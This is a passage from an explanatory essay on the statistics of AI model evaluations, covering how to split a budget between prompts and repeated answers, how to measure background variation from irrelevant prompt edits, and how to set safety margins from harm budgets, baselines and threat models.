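Miller gives formulas and invented examples, but little data on how much repeated answers help in practice. Wang measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests of correctness, such as maths and programming. In paired comparisons with one answer per question, variation between possible answers to the same question was usually larger than variation between questions.

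On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers did. For two versions of a model in training, tested on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, it contributed about a sixth as much. Variance is the square of the standard error, and averaging several answers per question divides the variance from random answers by the number of answers. The two sources therefore contribute equally at about 4 answers per question on MATH500 and about 36 on SWE-bench Verified.

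Sampling more answers per problem can make a small test much more sensitive. Wang finds that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if each model answers each problem once and the results aren't paired. Pairing alone lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

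The example of the 50 prompts follows the same pattern. For the developer's single answers, σ is about 71 points and τ is 5, so the randomness in the answers is the larger term until K = 200, where the two terms are equal. The developer drew 10,000 answers per prompt, 50 times that number. Repeated answers help up to a point that depends on the ratio of σ to τ, but well beyond it they add almost nothing.

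The ratio also depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, a test about the behaviour of short programs, answer variation was larger than question variation at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. All of Wang's data concern right and wrong answers, so evaluators who study refusals or flattery need to measure the ratio themselves. For instance, a new safety instruction might have no effect on most requests and a very large effect on a few, which would make τ much bigger.

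Wang also describes two extreme cases. In the first, one model answers 50 out of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. Their answers don't vary, but a different set of questions could easily produce a difference this large. In the second, one model is right 60% of the time on every question and the other 61%. The difference is the same on every question, so τ is zero, and enough answers to the same 100 questions will make it significant. Wang concludes that evaluators need a separate standard for effect size.

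### The claim that models make power almost free

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, and the low price of the models' answers has led to ambitious claims. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, lists "power amplification" among the main results. Yang claims that researchers who use a model can reach any statistical power they want by generating more responses, at almost no extra cost. One of Yang's examples calls for about 18,500 responses across four conditions, far more than most researchers could afford to collect from people. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

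The claim is correct if the question is how this model answers these particular prompts on average. But researchers who use simulated respondents want to learn about people, and more responses help much less with that. Yang's procedure therefore compares the model with at least 500 human responses and stops if the model's bias is as large as the effect of interest, because no number of model responses could then make up for the bias. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses.

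*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) argues that researchers should base sample size on the number of statistically independent units, such as distinct prompts, and not on the number of responses. Lin compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment. That person supplies 40 observations but counts as one participant. Treating those observations as independent is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication.

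Lin also cautions that models often give less varied responses than people do. Bisbee and colleagues put the variance of simulated responses into a standard sample-size formula and got a number that was only a fraction of the participants a study would really need. Low variance also inflates standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's d, which is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

Sampling more answers per prompt increases statistical power with very little effort, but only for questions about the prompts already in the sample. Safety evaluators are usually limited by their supply of realistic and varied scenarios.

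### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists made the same error with words long before anyone could sample a language model. Suppose researchers want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. They choose 20 nouns and 20 verbs, time a hundred volunteers, and find a significant difference. Their test treats the volunteers as a sample from a larger population but the words as the only nouns and verbs in the language. With enough volunteers, the researchers can be sure that people read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but the reason may be that one or two of the verbs are rare.

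In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study includes every case of interest, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger set. Clark reanalysed several published studies of how people store and retrieve word meanings, this time treating the words as a sample too, and concluded that the studies gave no reliable evidence for most of their main findings.

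Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that Clark's remedy was sometimes too strict, and that the usual test can be adequate if researchers match the words carefully or use each word in both conditions. The latter is a paired design, like the developer's. It removes stable differences between words, but not any variation in the treatment's effect from word to word, which is the τ² in the formula.

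Tal Yarkoni generalised Clark's argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). Psychologists hold many things constant besides words, such as tasks, instructions, experimenters and laboratories, and then generalise over them. One of his examples is a replication project in which 31 laboratories tested whether describing a robber's face makes witnesses worse at recognising it later. More than 2,000 people took part, but they all watched the same video of one robber. A hundred thousand more participants would have made the result for that video more precise, but the researchers would still have learned very little about other faces. Yarkoni recommends that researchers vary these features deliberately or make narrower claims.

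An AI evaluation usually holds even more constant. It may use one set of standing instructions, one grader, one language and one version of one model. Even a million answers collected this way can't show whether the result would hold if any of these changed.

### Training runs and models as sampling units

Suppose the developer now wants to compare two training methods and trains only one model with each. A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce somewhat different models. A difference between the developer's two models could therefore come from the methods or from the seeds.

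Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than they would be if the seed had no effect on a set of trivia questions, but less common on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes everyday descriptions. The seed matters on some tests, so evaluators can't assume it is harmless.

For a claim about training methods, each training run is also a sampling unit, so the formula needs another term for variation between runs. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, then with one run per method the standard error of the difference is at least √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 points, no matter how many prompts are used. With five runs per method, the minimum is about 1.3 points. Developers usually can't afford to train a large model five times. Without repeated runs, they can still conclude that one finished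 model differs from another, but not that the training method caused the difference.

The same reasoning applies to statements about language models in general. An evaluator who finds an effect in one model has a sample of one, and Lin points out that effects in one family of models often don't carry over to another. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only. Some methods for estimating the variation between models need about 20 models. Even 20 models may provide less information than 20 independent ones would, since many share training data or derive from the same earlier model.

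Using too few prompts also causes problems. Lin notes that with fewer than about 20 clusters, the usual clustered standard errors can be too small, and researchers need corrected versions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software that does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items, no matter how many times the evaluator has run each one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

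If a new prompt costs no more than another answer to an old one, it is best to use as many prompts as possible and sample one answer per prompt in each condition. For a fixed total number of answers, the standard error increases with K, the number of answers per prompt in each condition.

Good prompts usually cost more than answers, because someone has to write them and check that they are realistic. Suppose each new prompt costs c₁ and each pair of answers (one per condition) costs c₂. The number of answers per prompt and condition that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

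K = (σ/τ) × √(c₁/c₂)

Survey statisticians have long used the same rule to decide how many households to interview in each village. Under this rule, the recommended number of answers per prompt is higher when answers to the same prompt vary a lot or prompts are expensive, and lower when the effect varies a lot between prompts.

In the developer's example, σ/τ is about 14. If a prompt costs $2 and a pair of answers costs half a cent, then √(c₁/c₂) is 20 and the best K is about 280. The original design, with 50 prompts and 10,000 answers to each in each condition, cost $2,600. For the same money, the developer could have used about 760 prompts with 280 answers to each in each condition, which would have reduced the standard error from 0.71 points to 0.24 with fewer than half as many answers.

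The developer needs rough values of σ and τ beforehand, which a pilot study can supply. The effects observed in a pilot vary more than the true effects because they include answer noise. With 100 answers per prompt in each condition, the variance of the observed effects would be about 75 squared points, of which σ²/K = 50 is noise and 25 is τ². The developer has to subtract the noise before using the rule. Wang found that omitting this kind of correction on MATH500, with five answers per question, gave errors of about 70% in the estimated question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

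Sometimes the developer can't add prompts, for example because experts wrote a fixed set of dangerous scenarios. The developer can then stop at about K = 10 × σ²/τ², which is 2,000 answers per prompt and condition in this example. At that point the standard error is only 5% above the lowest value those prompts allow, and the remaining budget is better spent on another model or training run.

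## Measuring how much irrelevant changes move the result

Suppose the developer tests the new sentence on thousands of false claims and finds that it raises agreement by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1. The effect is 15 standard errors from zero, so the sentence almost certainly changes the model's behaviour. But the developer doesn't yet know whether the sentence's meaning contributed to the increase. An unrelated sentence of the same length or an extra line break might have raised agreement just as much.

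The developer can check this by making changes that should be irrelevant and measuring how far each one moves the result. The spread of those differences is the background level. Lykken suggested something similar for correlations when he asked for a Plimsoll mark.

### How to estimate the background level

The first step is to list changes that should not matter if the developer's hypothesis is right. Suppose the new sentence tells the model to be friendly, and the hypothesis is that friendliness makes it agree more. Suitable irrelevant changes would be:

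- synonyms for a few words in the existing instructions
- the same instructions in a different order
- different formatting, such as a list instead of a paragraph
- an unrelated sentence of the same length in the same place, perhaps about the company's opening hours

In a multiple-choice test, the developer can also reorder the answer options. It is best to write the list of irrelevant changes before seeing the results for the friendly sentence.

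The developer then runs each edit through the same evaluation as the friendly sentence, with the same false claims, settings and grader. Each edit yields one number, its average difference from the original instructions. (The τ of the previous section is something else: it measures how much the effect of a single change varies from prompt to prompt.)

The recorded differences vary partly because of sampling error, which the developer has to remove. If they have a standard deviation of 0.806 points and each has a standard error of 0.1, the background standard deviation is about √(0.806² − 0.1²), or 0.8 points. The developer can now compare the friendly sentence with the background:

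z = (d − m) / √(σ_b² + SE²)

Here d is the effect of the friendly sentence, m is the average effect of the irrelevant edits, σ_b is the background standard deviation and SE is the standard error of d. If m is zero, z is 1.5/√(0.64 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Testing the same effect against zero gives a z of 15. If the effects of irrelevant edits follow a bell curve, about 6% of them would move the result at least this far.

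Both figures are correct. The first shows that adding the sentence changed how often the model agrees. The second shows that this effect is only slightly unusual compared with the effects of irrelevant changes, which is weak evidence that friendliness is the reason. Collecting a hundred times as many answers would raise the first figure from 15 to 150, but the second only from 1.86 to 1.87.

If m is not zero, the developer has to subtract it. For example, if adding any sentence makes the model 1 point more agreeable on average, the friendly sentence's effect would be only half a point larger than that of a typical irrelevant one.

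The estimate of the background is also imprecise when there are few edits. With 20 edits, a 95% confidence interval for a background of 0.8 points runs from about 0.6 to 1.2, so z could range from 1.3 to 2.4. A simpler method gives a p-value without assuming a bell curve. The developer counts how many irrelevant edits moved the result at least as far as the friendly sentence did, adds one, and divides by the number of edits plus one. With 19 edits the p-value can't fall below 0.05, and a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 edits.

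### Efron's empirical null

This way of judging a result comes from genetics. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers compare each gene's activity between two groups of patients and get one z statistic per gene. If most genes have nothing to do with the disease, most of these statistics should follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which statisticians call the theoretical null.

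Real z statistics often don't fit the standard normal curve. *Choosing a Null Hypothesis in Large-Scale Tests* (Efron, 2004) examined 444 of them from a study of drug mutations. Most followed a normal curve with a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Efron proposed comparing each statistic with this curve, the empirical null. A z of 3 then becomes (3 + 0.35)/1.20, or 2.8, and a z of −3 becomes −2.2.

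To find the empirical null, the researcher assumes that most statistics near zero come from uninteresting genes, fits a bell curve to the middle of the distribution, and uses that curve to predict how many extreme values uninteresting genes would produce. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) assumes that at least 90% of the genes are uninteresting.

The choice of null can reverse a study's conclusion. One study compared 3,226 genes in seven breast cancer patients with one mutation and eight with another. A standard procedure, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. An empirical null can also make a test less strict. In a comparison of four men with HIV and four without, the observed curve was narrower than the theoretical one, with a standard deviation of about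 0.75, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

A wide curve can come from unmeasured differences between the groups, much like the crud factor. The researchers had not assigned mutations to the breast cancer patients, so the two groups may also have differed in age, race or general health, each of which could affect many genes. Researchers often check a test by shuffling the group labels and repeating the analysis, but this breaks the link between the groups and age, health and everything else. When Efron shuffled the breast cancer data, he got almost exactly the theoretical curve. An AI evaluator who shuffles answers between two prompts will likewise measure only the sampling error and miss the background.

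Another of Efron's examples is closer to the developer's problem. He compared the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students on a mathematics test in 3,748 California high schools. The typical gap was 19.2 percentage points, so finding a gap at a particular school would have revealed little. Efron subtracted the typical gap and looked for schools that were unusual. Even then, the schools' statistics had a standard deviation of 1.52, about 50% larger than the theoretical value of 1.

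The developer's calculation is the same, but in percentage points rather than z statistics. With a background of 0.8 points and a standard error of 0.1, the z statistics of irrelevant edits have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²/0.1²), or about 8.1. Dividing the z statistic of 15 by 8.1 gives 1.9 again.

Efron's method needs many cases, "at least in the hundreds" according to his *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007). An evaluator seldom has hundreds of interesting changes to compare, but can make irrelevant ones on purpose. Biologists call such cases negative controls. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls* (2023) compares several ways of building an empirical null for a data set on proteins. The versions that assumed a bell curve yielded anywhere from 102 to 240 discoveries. Only the two methods that used negative controls produced p-values that were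 spread roughly evenly, as they should be for uninteresting cases.

Small errors in the null can matter a great deal for extreme results, as *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns. If the true standard deviation is 0.95 and a researcher assumes 1, the p-value for a z of 4 comes out about 2.5 times too large. But Efron found that estimating the null instead of assuming it makes false discovery rates two or three times less precise near the usual cut-off. He calls the empirical null "an expensive luxury" and doesn't claim that it is always the right choice.

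### Koerding's threshold for correlations

The neuroscientist Konrad Koerding applies the same reasoning to correlations in an online explainer, *The Crud Factor*. He replaces the zero-difference hypothesis with the hypothesis that the true correlation is a random draw from the background of its field. For a correlation r in a sample of n people, the test statistic is

z = |atanh(r)| / √(σ_crud² + 1/(n − 3))

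Applying atanh hardly changes small correlations, but it makes their sampling variance close to 1/(n − 3). The other term, σ_crud, is the standard deviation of the background correlations. If σ_crud is 0.10, a correlation of 0.10 among 57,000 people (about the size of the Minnesota data set) has a z of about 24 when tested against zero, but about 1 when tested against the background correlations.

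Koerding estimates σ_crud from how all the variables in a data set vary together. He splits this shared variation into components and drops the largest ones, which ordinary statistical adjustment could remove. He then calculates √(Σλ²)/Σλ, where each λ is the variance of a remaining component. With 100 remaining components of equal variance, σ_crud is 0.10, and it is higher when a few components dominate. In many fields the variances decline slowly from one component to the next, so adjustment removes the largest few but leaves much of the background.

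Adding data helps little once n passes about 1/σ_crud² + 3, or about 100 people when σ_crud is 0.10, because the sampling error is then smaller than the background. The developer reaches a similar point at about 7,800 answers per prompt when comparing two prompts near 50%. At that point the standard error is 0.8 points, the size of the background, and further answers mostly measure the background more precisely.

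Koerding also gives a limit on how well any threshold can separate relevant from irrelevant changes by size alone. If a real effect adds μ to a background with standard deviation σ_crud, the lowest possible error rate is Φ(−|μ|/2σ_crud), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. This is 31% for an effect as large as the background standard deviation, and 17% for the developer's effect of 1.5 points and background standard deviation of 0.8. With the same background, an error rate of 5% would require an effect of about 2.6 points. Koerding adds that a better research design, such as one with randomisation or negative controls, can get past this limit.

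### Background levels in data about people

In *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'*, Ferguson and Heene (2021) estimated the background level of correlation by deliberately looking for meaningless correlations. Using a large American study of adolescents, they correlated self-reported delinquency with 15 variables that had little theoretical connection to aggression. In a second large data set, they correlated conduct problems with 14 nonsense variables. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and some were close to or above 0.10. Ferguson and Heene recommend that researchers not count a correlation below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

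That cut-off is easy to apply, but it comes from the larger nonsense correlations in one area of research. For a broader comparison, Owens, Potter and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibrating expectations about effect size*, calculated all 12,880 correlations between 161 variables in a study of 11,875 American children aged 9 and 10. Ignoring the sign, the median correlation was 0.03, and a tenth were 0.14 or more. Because these pairs include meaningfully related variables, the nonsense correlations in these data are probably even smaller. Lykken's guess of 0.20 for the average was far too high for this data set.

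The background also depended on the type of variable. Among pairs from the same domain, such as two measures of mental health, a tenth of the correlations were 0.30 or more. Among pairs from different domains, a tenth were 0.11 or more. Adjusting for age, sex, race, research site and the parents' income, education and marital status lowered the overall median only from 0.03 to 0.02, which fits Koerding's point about adjustment. A researcher who wants a cut-off should therefore base it on the same kind of data as their own, rather than use the 0.10 from research on aggression.

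### Background levels in language models

Researchers have known for several years that small changes to a prompt can change a model's test scores. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that changes to capitalization, spacing and separators could affect scores substantially, and Gupta and colleagues found that reordering the answer options could lower scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Most of this work used smaller models, so researchers could reasonably hope that the problem would disappear as models improved.

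In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six models whose parameters are public on edited questions from six multiple-choice tests. They used four kinds of edit. Word-level edits include typos and extra spaces. Padding adds spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the start and end. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases reword the question. An edit counted as harmless if it preserved the correct answer and all necessary information. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, and three experts checked the riskiest ones. They judged that 99.8% of the sampled edits kept all the crucial information.

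For each kind of edit, the table gives the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the worst-performing edit, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 4.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
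| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 14.8 points | 0.0 points |

The background level depends on both the type of edit and the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is about 17 times higher for word-level edits than for paraphrases, and GPT-5 was much more sensitive to paraphrases than Claude was. The paraphrases may also understate the effect of human rewording, because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise a question in a way that makes it easier for other models.

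These differences are often large enough to affect comparisons between models. A single edit changed the ranking of the six public models in 63% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, but three of the most damaging word-level edits still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without that reasoning. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive.

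The table's figures are worst cases, not standard deviations, so an evaluator can't use them as σ_b. The worst of many edits is usually further from the average than the worst of a few. If the effects follow a bell curve, the expected worst of three edits is about 0.8 standard deviations below the average, and the expected worst of a hundred is about 2.5 below.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers arises between versions of the same question, rather than between questions. The share was about half for most of the public models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so the variation may include ordinary randomness in the answers. The shares describe single questions, not average scores. If an edit turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and another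 10% from wrong to right, the model is very sensitive to the edit but its average score stays the same.

Because all of these tests measure accuracy, they don't show how much rewording changes how often a model refuses or agrees with false claims. The developer still has to measure that background variation directly.

### Random directions in steering experiments

In a steering experiment, researchers add a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to a model's hidden states as it generates text, instead of editing its prompt. They might calculate the vector by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then check whether adding it makes the model refuse more often.

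A large enough push in any direction may disturb the model and change how often it refuses. The researchers can estimate this background effect by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If their vector raises refusals by 12 points, and 50 random vectors have effects that average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, their vector's z-score relative to the random vectors is 2.4, however many answers they collect.

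Random vectors can be too easy a comparison, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of 1/64. If a model mostly uses a small number of directions, a random vector will barely overlap with them and will disturb the model less than a vector made from real text. A more demanding control is a vector built the same way as the one being tested, but from an irrelevant contrast, such as questions about cooking versus gardening, and scaled to the same length.

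### Calling a result crud without measuring the background

Orben and Lakens criticise psychologists for dismissing unwelcome results as crud. They say the crud factor should be a large inconvenience for the whole discipline, because it also casts doubt on welcome results.

Suppose a new version of a model helps with harmful requests 1.5 percentage points more often than the old one, and the developer attributes the increase to prompt sensitivity. To support that explanation, the developer has to measure how much rewording the requests changes the difference between the two versions. If the difference shifts by only 0.2 points, the increase is much larger than rewording would explain. If it shifts by 2 points, the developer has reason to doubt the increase, but also to doubt any 1.5-point safety improvement from the same test.

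Even a measured background depends on which edits the evaluator considers irrelevant. Going roughly by Claude Opus 4.5's figures, a 1.5-point effect is about four times as large as the worst paraphrase effect but less than a quarter of the worst word-level effect. Someone could therefore choose paraphrases to keep the result or typos to dismiss it. The edits should resemble the change of interest in everything except the feature under test, so a friendly sentence without spelling mistakes should be compared with other correctly spelled sentences. Evaluators can also publish every edit and its effect, so that readers can leave out those they consider unsuitable.

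An edit chosen as irrelevant sometimes turns out to be relevant. For example, a sentence about opening hours might make the model treat the conversation as customer service and become more agreeable. Removing such an edit because its effect is large would make the background variation look smaller than it is, so the developer needs a reason to remove it that would have applied before the test.

A broad background can also hide a real effect. The developer's z of 1.9 doesn't show that friendliness has no influence. With a background of 0.8 points, the friendly sentence's meaning could have changed the result by anywhere from -0.1 to +3.1 points. Collecting more answers won't narrow this range, because the developer has tested only one wording of the sentence.

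The developer can solve this by treating wordings as another sampling unit. Suppose the developer writes ten different friendly sentences, which raise agreement by 1.5 points on average, and compares them with 20 unrelated sentences whose average effect is zero. If the effects within each group have the same standard deviation as before, the standard error of the difference is √(0.65/10 + 0.65/20), or about 0.31 points, and z is 4.8. The developer would then have good evidence that friendliness itself makes the model agree more. Wang lists prompt formatting as a source of noise in a model's answers, and the developer can handle it similarly by choosing a format at random for each conversation in both groups.

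With thousands of wordings, even an average effect of 0.05 points would be distinguishable from the background variation, so the developer would need another way to decide whether an effect that small is worth acting on.

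## Deciding how large a difference must be to matter for safety

An average effect of 0.05 percentage points means one more bad answer in every 2,000. If the bad answer is agreeing that Napoleon was short, a developer can probably accept that. If it is working instructions for a nerve agent, and the model gets many such requests, the same effect could be disastrous. The evaluation data doesn't measure how much harm a bad answer would do, so the developer has to choose the smallest difference that would change the decision at hand, and should choose it before seeing the results.

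The background level helps the developer work out whether friendliness caused an effect, but it can't replace this choice, because a bad answer does the same damage whether friendliness or an extra line break caused it.

### Percentage points, ratios and standardised measures

Suppose the old version of a model helps with 1% of harmful requests and the new version helps with 2%. The difference is 1 percentage point. The risk ratio, which is the new rate divided by the old one, is 2. The odds ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, is 2.02 (the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate). Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of single answers (about 12 percentage points), is 0.08.

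The table adds two other changes for comparison. The last column assumes 10 million such requests.

| Change in rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's d | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.08 | 100,000 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 point | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 points | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.003 | 100 |

The first change doubles the rate of harmful answers and the second barely raises it, yet both produce the same number of extra harmful answers. The third also doubles the rate, but produces only a thousandth as many extra harmful answers as the first. If the developer cares about how many harmful answers the model gives, percentage points are the natural unit for the difference. A report that harmful answers "doubled" should also give the starting rate.

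Ratios are useful when the test is harder than real use. Evaluators often write prompts meant to trick the model, so the rate of harmful answers may be 10% in the test when it is 0.01% in ordinary traffic. If a new version raises the test rate from 10% to 20%, the rate in ordinary traffic is more likely to double to 0.02% than to rise by 10 percentage points. This is an assumption, and the developer should check it against real conversations where possible.

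### Why Cohen's d misleads for models

Psychologists like Cohen's d because it lets them compare results from different scales, but the low variance of models' answers often inflates it.

Suppose researchers ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it is to lie to a friend. The ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and rewording the question raises the average by 1 point, so Cohen's d (the change in the average divided by the standard deviation) is 0.05. A model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the rewording also raises their average by 1 point, so d is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. At temperature zero, the model's answers to a single prompt would not vary at all, and any difference between the two wordings would give an infinite d.

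The choice of standard deviation can also inflate d. In the earlier example with 50 false claims and 10,000 answers to each, the new sentence raised agreement by 1 point on average. Dividing this by the standard deviation of single answers, about 50 points, gives a d of 0.02. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the 50 per-prompt differences, about 5 points, gives 0.2. Researchers use both versions, so a reader who sees only "d = 0.2" can't tell which one it is.

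For this reason, Lin advises researchers to adjust how they interpret effect sizes, and to give more weight to whether a pattern holds across prompts and settings than to the size of any one estimate. To compare a model with people, researchers can also divide both differences by the people's standard deviation, which gives 0.05 for both in the lying example. For a safety decision, it is usually simpler to report the raw difference.

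### Starting from the decision

The most direct way to set a margin is to ask how large a difference would change what the developer does. Suppose a developer is considering a fix, costing $20,000 a month, that would stop a model from agreeing with false claims about the company's products. The model has a million relevant conversations a month, and each wrong agreement costs about $2 in refunds and staff time. The fix pays for itself if it prevents at least 10,000 wrong agreements a month, which is 1% of the conversations, so the smallest difference that matters is 1 percentage point.

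This ties the margin to an action, so nobody has to argue about whether 1 point is "large" in the abstract. But the result depends on whose costs the developer counts. If each wrong agreement also costs the customer $8, the margin falls from 1 point to 0.2, and a company that counts only its own costs will tolerate a difference five times too large.

A margin also has little use where results on both sides of it lead to the same action. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls and security measures. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's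 report on the testing of a new model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower of the two biological thresholds. It treats the model as having passed and applies the protections anyway. Anthropic argues that the model's exact position matters less once the protections are in place.

### A harm budget

Where the worry is a large number of separate harms, the developer can derive a margin from the number of extra harms that would be tolerable. If a change raises the rate of bad outputs by δ, then

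extra harms = N × δ × q

N is the number of exposures, meaning requests on which the model could produce the bad output, and q is the chance that one bad output causes harm. Setting the extra harms equal to the tolerable number B and solving for δ gives the margin:

δ = B / (N × q)

Suppose the model gets 10 million relevant requests a month, the developer would tolerate 100 extra harms a month, and every bad output counts as one harm, so q = 1. The margin is then 100/10,000,000, or 0.001 percentage points. The effect of 0.05 points would produce 5,000 extra harms a month, 50 times the limit. If only one bad output in 50 led to harm, the margin would be 0.05 points, and the same effect would produce exactly 100 extra harms a month.

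Developers can easily get the inputs wrong. N should count only the kind of request that was tested, so if the evaluator measured the rate on questions about medication, N is the number of those questions, not the model's total traffic. N and the budget B also have to cover the same period. If the product gets ten times as many users and the budget stays the same, the margin drops to 1 in a million. A developer who makes 20 changes a month also has to divide the budget among them. At the original traffic, an even split allows 5 extra harms per change, or a margin of 1 in 2 million.

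Margins this small are hard to test directly, because measuring very rare outputs takes enormous samples. It may help to express the margin as a proportion of the present rate and test it on difficult prompts, where bad outputs are more common. If the model gives a bad output to 1 in 10,000 relevant requests, an increase of 1 in 100,000 raises that rate by 10%. On a set of difficult prompts where the present rate is 10%, the same proportional increase is one percentage point. This works only if a change raises the rate by about the same proportion on difficult and ordinary prompts.

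The big advantage of a harm budget is that anyone who disagrees with the margin can point to the input they dispute. It suits frequent, moderate harms such as bad medical advice, where a developer may be able to estimate q from complaints or follow-up studies.

This method works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer will accept an expected 0.001 extra catastrophes a year, and the model gets 10,000 relevant requests a year. The margin is 10 percentage points if one harmful answer in a million leads to a catastrophe, but 0.01 points if one in a thousand does. The developer has no past cases from which to estimate this probability, q, so they could defend almost any margin in this range. Choosing B, the number of harms to accept, is also a moral judgement, and the people who would suffer the harms may not agree that 100 a month is tolerable.

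### Comparison with systems and tools that people already have

A developer who can't say how many harms are tolerable may still know of a system that people accept. If the current version of a model is in wide use and nobody thinks it should be withdrawn, a new version that gives bad answers only slightly more often is probably acceptable too. The developer doesn't need to estimate q for this comparison, because q is roughly the same for both versions.

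However, an old system may be accepted only because nobody has measured its harms. Also, if each new version is allowed to be half a point worse than the one before, ten releases can make the system 5 points worse without any of them failing the test. Medical researchers call this biocreep when it happens with a series of new drugs. The remedy is to compare every version with the same reference.

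The natural way to judge a model's dangerous knowledge is to compare what a person could do with and without the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* argues that evaluators should measure an AI's usefulness against the most accessible alternative, which for planning a biological weapon is the internet. A model that recites facts from the first page of search results adds little risk, even if it scores well on a quiz.

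This comparison can also drift. Suppose each new model makes people 1.3 times as successful at a dangerous task as the previous model did. An evaluator who lets the control group use the previous model will find only a 1.3-fold increase each time, even though after five models people are 3.7 times as successful as they were at the start. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic avoided this by measuring success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline like this measures the total growth in danger, while a current baseline measures what one more release adds when similar models are already public. A developer deciding on a single release may prefer the current baseline, but if every developer uses it, nobody is responsible for the total increase.

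### Expert threat modelling

In threat modelling, experts work out step by step how a harm could come about, then look for the size of change that would make it much more likely. The research organisation Forethought did this for AI systems that speed up AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* starts from a company whose algorithms improve enough each year to halve the computing power needed to train an equally good model. If progress became three times as fast, the company would go through three halvings in a year, which has the same effect as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much computing power. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more computing power, but starting from an already extremely capable model.

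The author thinks a threefold acceleration could be extremely dangerous and recommends that companies pause, by default, when they detect a twofold one. The lower threshold leaves room for error, since progress could speed up further soon after reaching three times the old pace. With the same halving time, a twofold acceleration corresponds to 4 times as much computing power in a year.

Threat modelling is attractive mainly because it can produce a margin for events that have never happened, but that margin rests on a chain of judgements. Another expert could accept the arithmetic and still think that a factor of 8 is manageable, or that 4 is already too much. Experts can also disagree about the steps themselves. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that the specialists it surveyed generally considered hands-on laboratory skill important for making biological weapons, but some thought that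 people overstate how much of a barrier it is. If those specialists are right, a model that offers only written advice is more dangerous than the others believe.

### Cohen's labels

Many researchers use psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for d, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, instead of deciding for themselves how large a difference matters. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes software that evaluates models on up to millions of examples and reports effect sizes next to p-values. Mitra lists Cohen's labels as the conventional guide to interpreting those effect sizes.

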